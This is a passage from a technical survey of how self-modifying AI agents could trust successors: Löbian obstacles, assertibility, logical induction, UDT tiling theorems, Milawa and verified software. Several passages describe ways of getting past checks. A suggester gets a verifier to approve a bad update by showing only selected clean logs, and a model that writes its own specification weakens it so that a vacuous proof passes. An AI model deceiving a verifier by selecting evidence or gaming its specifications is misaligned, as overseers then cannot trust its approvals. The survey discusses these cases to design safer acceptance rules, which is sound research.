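4. Whatever we have proved is assertible, so L is assertible, which contradicts step 2.

Weaver also drops the usual assumption that every sentence of the form A(φ) is either true or false, because it causes problems with sentences like L.

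He adds a "box rule" to make assertibility useful. Under this rule, a proof of A(φ) permits any action that a proof of φ permits. A machine can then act on an assistant's report that it has proved φ without checking the proof. If the machine proves "either φ, or I can prove φ", it can conclude A(φ) in both cases and act. A proof that every φ(n) is provable also permits any action that a proof of "φ(n) for every n" permits.

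The original arithmetic axioms must be true, not just consistent. Adding to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that it is inconsistent gives a consistent system, but with Weaver's additions that system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, and the box rule permits any action. Weaver's 2025 system even proves that assuming 0 = 1 is not assertible leads to a contradiction. He takes this to mean only that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, and he proves the system itself consistent.

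The box rule lets a machine trust one result at a time. Approving a successor that acts for itself means approving all its future actions, which Weaver considers much harder. His solution counts layers of assertibility. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that the goal is assertible, that this is itself assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers. The second agent needs κ₂ layers and the third needs κ₃, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1 and κ₂ = κ₃ + 1. If the first agent knows that its successor will have a proof with κ₂ layers, it can conclude that this result is assertible, which adds the one layer it needs.

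All the agents use the same formal system, but ordinary whole numbers can't keep going down by 1 forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution unless its terms change. His argument also works for any goal, so each agent could leave pressing the button to the next.

### Self-reference in higher-order logic

Most of these results exist only as proofs on paper. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the step from "φ is provable" to "φ" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite number so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. This let them build a model of higher-order logic inside the logic itself. If φ is provable, it is true in the model, and they showed how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model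 and outside it.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, since the trusting system has an assumption that the trusted system lacks. In this, it resembles one step on the ladder from T₁ to T₀. To cover systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used a relative of parametric polymorphism. Their work shows that a machine can fully check such reasoning, but the guarantee depends on much stronger assumptions than ordinary software verification needs.

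### Leaving the verifier fixed

A simpler method drops the requirement that the incumbent prove its reasoning is sound. The incumbent accepts a successor if it can prove, by reading the successor's code, that the successor will take only actions proved safe in T and will hold any successor it builds to the same rule. The designers, who chose T, take responsibility for the claim that T proves only truths. T and the rule stay fixed, but everything else can change, including the methods for finding proofs.

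*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an acceptance rule of this kind for a programming-language interpreter that can modify itself. A person or a language model proposes a change and supplies a proof, which a small trusted program checks. One proposed change makes the interpreter multiply when a program uses a number as a function, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The rule accepts this change because a proof shows that it only adds to the original language. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

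Amin's design has several levels, and a system can change the acceptance criteria at one level if the change passes the check one level up. The program that checks the proofs still has to be trusted. Criteria like those in the example would also reject a change that corrected a wrong result.

A commenter on one of Demski's posts preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. In the commenter's view, the rest of the AI could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to prove or argue that such an AI would end up with desirable properties. The commenter thought the Löbian obstacle matters for full self-improvement up to superintelligence, but adds a good deal of difficulty that a more limited system could avoid.

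Demski did not rule this approach out, but he doubted it would work for a learning system whose internal algorithm nobody understands. Such a system might contain agents with their own views about self-improvement, and keeping the outer algorithm fixed would not exclude them. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would already mean its parts were too contained to improve themselves. That is true, but nobody has shown how to get such a guarantee for a trained network.

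Demski had lost interest in solving the obstacle with logic. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and required solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought it was better to prove safety properties of a system as a whole than to prove that every action is safe.

The main objection to a fixed verifier is that the system can never improve how it judges changes to itself. Suppose a later version discovers that statistical tests are a better way to judge retrained networks, as in Example B. If the verifier accepts only proofs, the system cannot switch to those tests. If the verifier uses ZFC, the system will always miss improvements whose value depends on ZFC being consistent. A bug in the verifier or a false axiom about the hardware also remains until someone outside the system fixes it.

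Under this restriction, the incumbent can still replace the verifier with a faster one if it proves that the new verifier accepts only statements that the old one could also have accepted, as the Milawa prover does. It doesn't have to prove that the old verifier is sound. The system can improve its speed and its search for proofs, but people have to decide when to change the axioms. This is a minor drawback for a developer who expects to supervise the system anyway, but it could be a serious one for a system that must operate for centuries without human help.

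### The methods compared

| Method | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referring condition | Nothing, because it approves every action | All protection |
| Plain tower | Nothing, because every system in it is inconsistent | All protection |
| Guarded tower | An endless line of successors that never falls below Peano arithmetic | Truth: it proves ZF inconsistent and can put off a task forever |
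| Parametric polymorphism | One system for all versions, with true axioms | Any knowledge of how many steps the guarantee covers |
| Restricted trust (Fallenstein and Soares) | An endless line of successors whose systems prove only truths | Goals with no deadline or discounting, such as the button |
| Assertibility with the box rule (Weaver) | Trust in proofs that the machine has not read | General approval of a successor that acts for itself |
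| Layers of assertibility (Weaver) | Approval of successors that act for themselves | Ordinary numbers for the layers, and protection against endless delay |
| Higher-order logic (Fallenstein and Kumar) | A machine-checked step from "provable" to "true" | Independence from large cardinal assumptions |
| Fixed verifier | Unlimited changes to everything else, under a rule that people can inspect | The system's ability to adopt stronger axioms or a different standard |

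## Trusting a successor when beliefs are probabilities

The Löbian obstacle does not apply to an agent that acts on probabilities, because the agent can accept any successor it expects to do better on average. But it still needs a general reason to trust the successor's estimates, and an estimate is harder to trust in advance than a proof.

### How new information reverses an estimate

A valid proof stays valid when new information arrives, because adding a premise never invalidates a step. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and estimates of expected utility lack it. A proof that a change has positive expected utility given today's evidence will still be valid tomorrow, but a decision made tomorrow depends on the evidence available then.

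This matters for the agent that Fallenstein and Soares designed, in which a suggester proposes an action with a proof and a verifier checks the proof. A biased suggester can't mislead the verifier, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the suggester found it. Suppose instead that the suggester supplies evidence, which the verifier uses to estimate the action's expected utility.

Suppose accepting an update is worth 10 units if it is good and −10 if it is bad, while rejecting it is worth 0. The verifier starts with a 40% probability that the update is good. Ten trial runs each produce a log, which has a 60% chance of being error-free if the update is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. Three logs are error-free and seven contain errors.

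| Logs the verifier sees | Probability that the update is good | Expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −2 |
| The three clean ones | 69% | +3.8 |
| All ten | 12% | −7.7 |

The suggester can get the update accepted by showing only the clean logs, without making a single false statement.

Suppose an incumbent is considering a successor whose suggester shows the verifier three clean logs whenever it can find them. A good update produces at least three clean logs 99% of the time, and a bad one 83% of the time. Only 44% of the updates the successor accepts will then be good, and the average accepted update will lose 1.2 units. Yet the verifier will calculate a 69% chance that each accepted update is good. The incumbent therefore cannot infer from the verifier's approval that an update is probably good.

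If the verifier read all ten logs and accepted only updates that were more likely to be good than bad, the incumbent could trust it and would expect to gain about 1.5 units per proposed update. Reversals are therefore harmless if the successor considers all the evidence. The verifier could also correct for the selection if it knew how the suggester chose the logs, but the design is meant for suggesters that nobody fully understands. No verifier can read all the evidence when it includes the results of calculations, because there are always more calculations to do.

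### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that judges a successor like itself must assign probabilities to statements about probabilities, including its own. Such statements can reproduce the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false." Alfred Tarski used this paradox to prove that a consistent formal language of the usual kind cannot define its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, found by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász.

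Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ in a language that has its own symbol for P. The probabilities obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the probability of φ is 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

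That small gap avoids the paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2":

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this. It is then certain of G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The system is certain of this too, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
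3. So P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) is within any chosen distance of 1/2, but it is undecided about whether P(G) is below 1/2. It gives that claim a probability of 1/2, as it should.

If the system had to know its probabilities exactly, it would be certain in step 3 that P(G) = 1/2 and therefore that G is false, and the contradiction would return.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist with a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution but gives no practical way to compute it. Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible. The principle also covers only one fixed set of probabilities, and a successor that has made new observations has different ones. In addition, an agent can know its own estimate to within a millionth without knowing whether that estimate is accurate.

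### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI published logical induction, a theory for reasoners that have to work out these consequences over time.

A logical inductor gives sentences prices between 0 and 1 and revises them every day. A price of 0.3 means a probability of 30%, and it is also the cost of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. A theorem prover publishes more proved sentences each day, and imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the current prices.

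The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. To exploit them, a trader must be able to make unlimited gains while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. (The criterion values the trader's shares in every way that is consistent with the sentences proved so far.)

For example, suppose the inductor kept pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.3. As far as anyone knows, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each sentence would gain 0.2 per share on average. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must move towards 0.1 unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

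Garrabrant and his co-authors also proved a self-trust theorem. Let f(n) be a day later than n, let φₙ be a sentence, and let pₙ be a probability. Let Sₙ be a number that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, rises steadily as that price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 above that. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and write Eₙ for an expected value calculated from the prices on day n. Then

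Eₙ[φₙ × Sₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[Sₙ] − eₙ, where the error eₙ tends to 0 as n grows

Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 90%, its present probability for that sentence is at least about 90%. The incumbent in the example with the logs lacked this kind of trust, because it expected only 44% of the approved updates to be good when the verifier would put the figure at 69%.

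The theorem requires efficient methods for generating φₙ, pₙ and δₙ, and the later day f(n) must not take too long to compute. It has other limits that matter more for self-modification:

- The error shrinks in the long run, but the theorem gives no date by which it will be small. On any particular day it may be large, so the theorem provides no bound for a single decision.
- A small error can matter a great deal when the supposition is unlikely. If pₙ is 0.9, Eₙ[Sₙ] is 0.01 and the error is 0.005, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 40%.
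- The later prices come from the same program after more thinking. A successor with rewritten code may not be a logical inductor.

The theorem is also about beliefs, so it doesn't establish that the agent will want its later self to choose its actions.

### Two attempts in 2018

The index on LessWrong lists two posts by the contributor Diffractor on whether an agent that uses a logical inductor will keep its way of choosing actions. In the first, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step. Under certain assumptions, it eventually expects its own choices over the next c steps to do at least as well as any efficiently computable sequence of choices.

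The main assumption is that the agent's expected utility for "whatever I choose" approaches its expected utility for the action it does choose. This must hold even if its last c choices had been different. There are 2^c such histories, or about a million when c is 20, and the proof fails if c keeps growing. The rival sequence also can't respond to observations or to the inductor's prices. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself only to rivals whose moves it could calculate in advance, which excludes a more capable successor.

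The second, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, allows for successors that the agent cannot yet predict. It concludes that an expected-utility maximiser will keep choosing expected-utility maximisers as successors if four assumptions hold at every step:

1. The expected utility of "whatever I choose" equals that of the action the agent does choose.
2. The environment is fair, meaning that a sequence of actions is worth the same whichever decision rule produced it.
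3. When the time comes, the agent can calculate what a rival program would do next, and copy it.
4. The agent's present expectations, given some fact about its next action, match what it expects its later expectations to be given that fact.

Diffractor illustrated the third assumption with an environment that rewards the hamster dance. The agent only partly remembers the steps, but another program contains all of them. If the agent can calculate that program's next step, it can copy the step and keep its own decision rule. Otherwise it has a reason to replace itself with the other program.

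Diffractor thought the proof might have serious problems and hoped it would get "a good kicking". A commenter challenged the fourth assumption, pointing out that a logical inductor does not become certain of a true but undecidable sentence, even in the limit. Diffractor replied that the proof uses only facts the agent will have settled by the next step, but later became less confident about the assumption.

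The proof also needs exact equalities, whereas a logical inductor has the relevant properties only in the limit. Another difficulty is that an agent has no data on actions it never tries, so its estimates for them may be nonsense. Exploring with occasional random actions would provide the data, but the proof assumes that the successor always takes the action with the highest estimate. Diffractor still found it promising that the proof requires looking only one step ahead, which might keep errors from building up.

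### An agent that has no commitments to make

Demski took up the problem again in 2024. Designers want to know whether a system would remove its safeguards if it could, even when they think they have prevented it from changing itself. Demski and colleagues also hope that the conditions for one AI to trust another will help explain when people can trust an AI and when an AI would let people correct it.

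Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have committed to before it learned anything about its situation. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that has seen heads refuses to pay, since it has nothing left to gain. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. If the maximiser could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays, so its decision rule does not tile. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to make this change.

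*In defense of open minded UDT* noted that no tiling theorem for UDT was known. In 2025, Demski and colleagues gave several, which they call mathematical sketches.

The simplest result covers a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses its whole policy at once. Its one assumption is that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But choosing a whole policy means planning a response to every possible observation in advance. With thirty yes-or-no inputs and two possible actions, the number of policies has over 300 million digits.

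A more realistic version of UDT chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green each time. Demski and colleagues assume in their second theorem that such failures do not occur, and they admit that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption.

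### The assumptions of the third theorem

The third theorem lets the agent reason about its own later choice without knowing what that choice will be. For example, a robot in a workshop could rewire itself so that it always recharges when its battery is low. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each change fixes the response to one other observation (here, a low battery), and that response is not itself a self-modification.
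- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then recharging by choice.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects its later choice, as part of the best pair of actions, to be worth at least as much as the best pair it can now identify.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later action, judged by itself, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
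- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its own rule.

Fairness implies that rewiring is worth no more than some pair of ordinary actions, such as pretending to rewire now and recharging later, and so no more than the best pair. By the third assumption, the agent expects its later choice to achieve the value of the best pair, and the last two assumptions imply that it will make this choice without rewiring. So it never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

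Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like the probabilities that Christiano and his co-authors describe.

Demski and colleagues would like to adapt the theorem to logical inductors, but there are two problems. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. It is also hard to define a policy that responds to an inductor's current beliefs, because a complete description of those beliefs is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. Demski and colleagues outline a method due to Sam Eisenstat for the second problem, but they only conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

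### When the agent misjudges its later self

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error in the result is also at most ε. If utility runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and the best ordinary action is worth 0.80, no self-modification will seem worth more than 0.81. Errors in the last two assumptions also simply add to the total.

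The paper then gives conditions under which the average of these errors over all rounds falls to zero. The set of actions must be finite, and the agent's estimates must come to match the average rewards it actually receives. Limited self-modification and fairness must still hold. In addition, the paper needs one of the following:

- The agent's choice in one situation provides no evidence about its choice in the other, and one action is best whatever happens in the other.
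- The action that the agent actually takes is the best reply to every choice it might make in the other situation.
- The agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, although exploration takes up an ever smaller share of its time.

The first condition rules out cases where an action is better whatever the agent's other choice is, but the agent still expects less from it. For example, action X earns 0.9 if the other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while Y earns 0.8 or 0.1. If choosing X is a sign that the other choice will be bad, and choosing Y is a sign that it will be good, the agent expects 0.2 from X and 0.8 from Y. The first two options also assume that the highest-value action in the situation is not a self-modification, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

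Exploration avoids these assumptions, but it requires the average reward for each combination to stay the same over time, and the agent must keep trying combinations that it expects to be bad. Trying them is reasonable for a program that can be reset after each game, but not for one whose mistakes are permanent.

An agent's average error can also fall to zero while some of its individual errors remain large. Suppose its error is 1, the maximum, in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and zero in all other rounds. After a million rounds the average error is only seven in a million, but the agent will make another maximal error in round ten million. Yudkowsky argued for requiring proof for changes where one such error is enough to cause a disaster.

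### Leaving the decision rule alone and approving an improvement

The theorems about UDT give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how it decides. An acceptance rule must also identify candidates better than the incumbent. In the third theorem no such candidate exists, because the agent can already do anything a modified version of itself could do. Real systems mostly change because a modified version could do things the current one can't.

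The faster sorting routine in Example A produces the same outputs sooner, and an agent running the old code cannot match that speed by choosing different actions. Retraining the network in Example B changes its responses to a huge number of inputs at once, which violates the assumption of limited self-modification. Demski and colleagues expect some of the limits can be relaxed, but point out that an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

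The theorems also don't require the agent to reject a change it considers exactly as good as no change. Diffractor's proof makes the agent favour its own decision rule in such a tie. An agent without this preference could give up its decision rule without lowering its expected utility.

No published result yet shows that a probabilistic agent with realistic computing power can approve a more capable successor and bound the risk of that one decision. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe a follow-up based on Garrabrant's suggestion that the instances of a UDT agent might communicate. In *Coherent care*, Demski was still working towards his next theorem. He acknowledged that a designer must supply a UDT agent's prior beliefs, and that it is unclear what those should be in real life, including which mathematical truths the agent should know at the start.

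## Proving changes to real software

Some working programs, including a few compilers and one theorem prover, already generate or replace parts of their own code with a proof that the new code meets a fixed specification. Because the specification is fixed, none of them has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The obstacles are more practical, since proofs take a lot of work and people often find it hard to state exactly what a program should do.

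### Code that changes while it runs

Most proofs about programs use a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. A basic claim, written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before code C runs, Q will be true afterwards. For example, if x is 3 before the instruction "add 1 to x", it is 4 afterwards. To verify a long program, one proves a claim for each instruction and chains the claims together, using the Q of each as the P of the next.

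This method assumes that the instructions stay the same while the program runs. Suppose a program's first instruction overwrites its second, replacing "add 1 to x" with "add 100 to x". If x starts at 3, a proof based on the original listing would show that x ends at 4, but it ends at 103. Programs that write code as they run are common. A web browser, for example, contains a just-in-time compiler, which translates the code on a web page into machine instructions and runs them immediately.

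Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped the assumption in 2007 by treating code as ordinary data in memory. In their logic, P and Q can describe the bytes that make up the next instructions as well as the values of variables. After the first instruction in the example, Q includes the fact that the second instruction is now "add 100 to x", so the proof gives 103. The logic also allows a proof about code that uses one region of memory to leave out the other regions. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later presented an automatic analyser that had been proved correct, with results on several of the self-modifying examples from the 2007 work.

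Real processors add a difficulty because they keep copies of instructions in a cache to save time, and may run an old copy after the program has overwritten the original in memory. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) models the memory and the instruction cache of an x86 processor separately. In its logic, newly written bytes count as data, and a proof can treat them as code only after something, such as a certain kind of jump, brings the cache up to date.

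With this model, Myreen verified what he believed to be the first just-in-time compiler with such a proof. It translates a toy language of eight instructions, enough to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Myreen defined a relation between the states of the toy program and the processor, and proved that every step preserves it. The machine code therefore gives the same result as the toy program, provided the program finishes and the computer has enough memory. In one of his two versions, the generated code can call the compiler while it runs, and the compiler may alter the code that called it.

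Progress since then has been gradual. In *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023) still described verifying a complete just-in-time compiler as "daunting". They saved work by reusing the proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler. In *Smocq*, a student poster, Buzzetti (2026) verified a toy program that changes parts of its own instructions, but only sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher, a tool that updates software without stopping it.

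A single proof can cover all the code a just-in-time compiler generates, because the compiler translates every instruction by a fixed rule. If candidate changes come from guesswork or a language model, there is no such rule to verify in advance, so each change needs its own proof.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker

Jared Davis's Milawa is the closest thing to a working system that improves itself by proof. It is a theorem prover, a program that helps people build proofs and then checks them. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of code, about 800 of which form a simple proof checker. This checker accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step.

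Such proofs can be enormous, so Milawa lets a user install a better checker. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how this works:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. The kernel compiles the same definition into a program that can run.
2. The user states a "fidelity claim": whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is also a proof of that formula that the original checker would accept.
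3. The checker now in use checks a proof of the fidelity claim.
4. The user gives the "switch" command. The kernel confirms that the fidelity claim is among its proved theorems, and uses the new checker from then on.

For example, the second checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. The original checker needs an intermediate line, "not A, or A", which it combines with "A or B" to get "B or A". To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that produces the long version, then proved that its output is always a valid proof with the right conclusion. The second checker never has to run this function, because knowing that the long proof exists is enough to justify the shortcut.

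Davis used a sequence of eleven checkers, because a proof that the last one is faithful would have been far too long for the first one to check. The second adds 26 simple rules of logic, and the proof that it is faithful takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Later ones can rewrite formulas and split a problem into cases, and the eleventh can carry out a whole sequence of proof-finding methods as one step. Davis explains on his website that checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on, so anyone who trusts A can trust them all.

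Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by building a proof of the same theorem for each checker:

| Checker | Size of proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (the attempt failed after using 25 GB) | None |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

### Why the Löbian obstacle does not stop Milawa

Write □φ for "the original checker would accept some proof of φ", and □′φ for the same claim about the new checker. The fidelity claim is then

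□′φ → □φ

An agent that wants to trust a successor's conclusions needs □φ → φ, but by Löb's theorem a system can prove this only when it can already prove φ. The fidelity claim only compares two programs that check proofs and does not address whether φ is true. Milawa can prove this claim by examining the new checker's rules one at a time. All eleven checkers use the same logic, so Milawa does not have to adopt a weaker one at each switch.

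The switch still depends on the logic being sound. If Milawa's logic could prove a false fidelity claim, the kernel would install a checker that accepts formulas with no original proof. Milawa does not prove that this can't happen, so its designers take responsibility for the logic, as with any fixed verifier.

Davis and Myreen supplied the missing assurance with another theorem prover, HOL4, which has a stronger logic. In HOL4 they proved that Milawa's rules lead only to true statements and that the kernel follows those rules. The kernel runs on Jitawa, a runtime system they wrote for it, and they proved that Jitawa's 8,200 lines of machine code execute the kernel correctly. Together, these results mean that Milawa will never report a false statement as proved when it runs on Jitawa. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent Milawa could not have proved this about itself. This resembles one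 step on the ladder from T₁ to T₀, with HOL4 above Milawa and no formal system above HOL4.

Milawa's rule is not enough for an agent that must conclude that its goal will be reached. Suppose the successor uses the new checker and takes action b only after finding a proof of Works(b), the claim that b achieves the goal. From the fidelity claim, the incumbent can conclude that the original checker would also accept a proof of Works(b). But the incumbent still cannot conclude Works(b), the step that failed in the three-line argument for trusting a successor.

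The rule also doesn't require a new checker to be better than the old one. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install, though useless. Once installed, it would be hard to remove, because the kernel could then switch only to a checker whose fidelity claim the user had already proved. Milawa's improvements come from the people who choose the candidate checkers, and the proofs ensure that a bad choice never makes Milawa accept a false theorem.

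### What proof has cost

The best-documented proof effort is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for seL4, it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original verification covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

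That total includes the kernel's design and much new research. NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation where the project took place, attributed 12 person-years to verifying the kernel and 10 to developing formal methods that later projects could reuse. It estimated that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for developing a similar kernel by traditional engineering. Milawa and Jitawa together took about 4 person-years.

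Verifying 7,500 lines in 12 person-years is a rate of about 625 lines per person-year. The code surrounding an AI agent might easily reach 100,000 lines, which would take 160 person-years to verify at that rate. The real figure could be lower because methods can be reused, or higher because large programs have more interactions between their parts.

A self-modifying system also has to keep its proofs up to date. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that the seL4 proof was the only one of its scale to be kept current as the system's requirements, design and code changed over almost a decade. A change like Example A, the faster sorting routine, affects only the proofs that depend on how that routine works. Proofs that use only its specification remain valid. But a change to a data structure that the whole program uses can break proofs everywhere, and a human team would struggle to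 keep up with the repairs if the system changed itself daily.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models may remove much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies the need to write proofs by hand as the main reason verified software remains rare. Models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects faulty ones, so nobody has to trust the model. Milawa already separates finding proofs from checking them. Its user interface lets people skip proofs and add any axiom, because a statement counts as a theorem only once the kernel has checked its proof.

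In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, using 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the gaps do not reflect the languages alone. Success on the related task of getting Dafny programs through the verifier rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

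Longer proofs followed in 2026. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, an AI agent turned two pen-and-paper mathematical proofs into machine-checked proofs of about 2,000 lines each, for about $140 each in model use. At that price per line, a proof as long as seL4's would cost about $14,000. This comparison favours the agent, which had a finished argument to follow and feedback from human reviewers.

A much larger project used agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the hardware level. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) reports a development of 1.6 million lines, eight times the length of the seL4 proof. People don't need to read most of this text, provided the checker accepts it and it establishes the intended theorem. Its length slows the work, however, because the agents must wait for the checker. The agents could change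 the specifications of individual functions as well as the proofs. If two specifications conflicted, the proof of the main theorem failed, which exposed the mistake. People still had to judge the main theorem and the axioms behind it.

Proving theorems about existing systems code remains hard for models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) found that language models struggled to prove theorems from seL4, and added fixed rules that repair a model's faulty proof steps. *RAIN* (2026) instead has an agent work much as a human proof engineer does, and the Rocq theorem prover checks the result.

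A high success rate means little if the specification is weak or missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, where an "ensures" clause states what a routine must deliver. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause. For these, the verifier had proved properties such as that the program halts, but not that it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in the separate specification, though Vempaty and colleagues caution that a clause without such a reference can still be meaningful.

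They also tested their own method, which rejects programs without this link to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. One of their examples shows how this can happen. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets the specification. Given the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0, and the proof is valid. (A failed test does not always point to the specification, since the test itself can be wrong.)

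For self-modification, this means that the proposer must not control the specification. If a language model writes the new sorting routine in Example A along with its specification and proof, it can make the proof easy by weakening the specification. The specification and the list of permitted axioms must come from another source, and the candidate must not be able to change them.

### Bugs in verified systems

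Two studies looked for bugs in programs with proofs of correctness. Both found that the verified parts were reliable and that most of the bugs were outside them.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If the versions disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. This included CompCert at first, but its errors came from parts its proof did not cover, such as the stage that first processes the C source. After its developers fixed these errors, about six years of processor time spent testing found no more wrong code.

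One of the CompCert bugs came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the rule that a certain number in an instruction has to fit in 16 bits. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that does not exist and still satisfy its proof. The assembler, which runs next, caught the error.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to agree on shared data. In 2017 they reported 16 bugs, found by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven of the 16 were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers, although distributed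 systems often go wrong there. They then built a testing tool that focuses on the boundaries of the proof, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Specifications can be as faulty as code. In seL4, according to NICTA, testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Attempting a proof exposes many specification errors, because some claims turn out to be contradictory or impossible to prove. But a consistent specification that describes the wrong behavior can still go undetected. Even small, carefully reviewed code benefits from verification. Davis and Myreen found two minor bugs in Milawa's kernel that many careful readers had missed, although neither seemed to let anyone prove a false statement.

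Davis and Myreen also list what a sceptic could still doubt about Milawa. HOL4 could contain a bug, or the computer that ran it could have made an error. Their model of the x86 processor could be mistaken, and a real processor may not match even a correct model. Jitawa relies on an unverified operating system to protect its memory. A definition could mean something slightly different from what Davis and Myreen intended.

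Testing complements proof. A designer who has proved Example A can still run the new routine on real hardware and compare its output with the old one's. This test covers only a few lists, but it also checks the compiler, the processor and the surrounding code, which the proof assumes are correct.

### What verifiers can prove about trained networks

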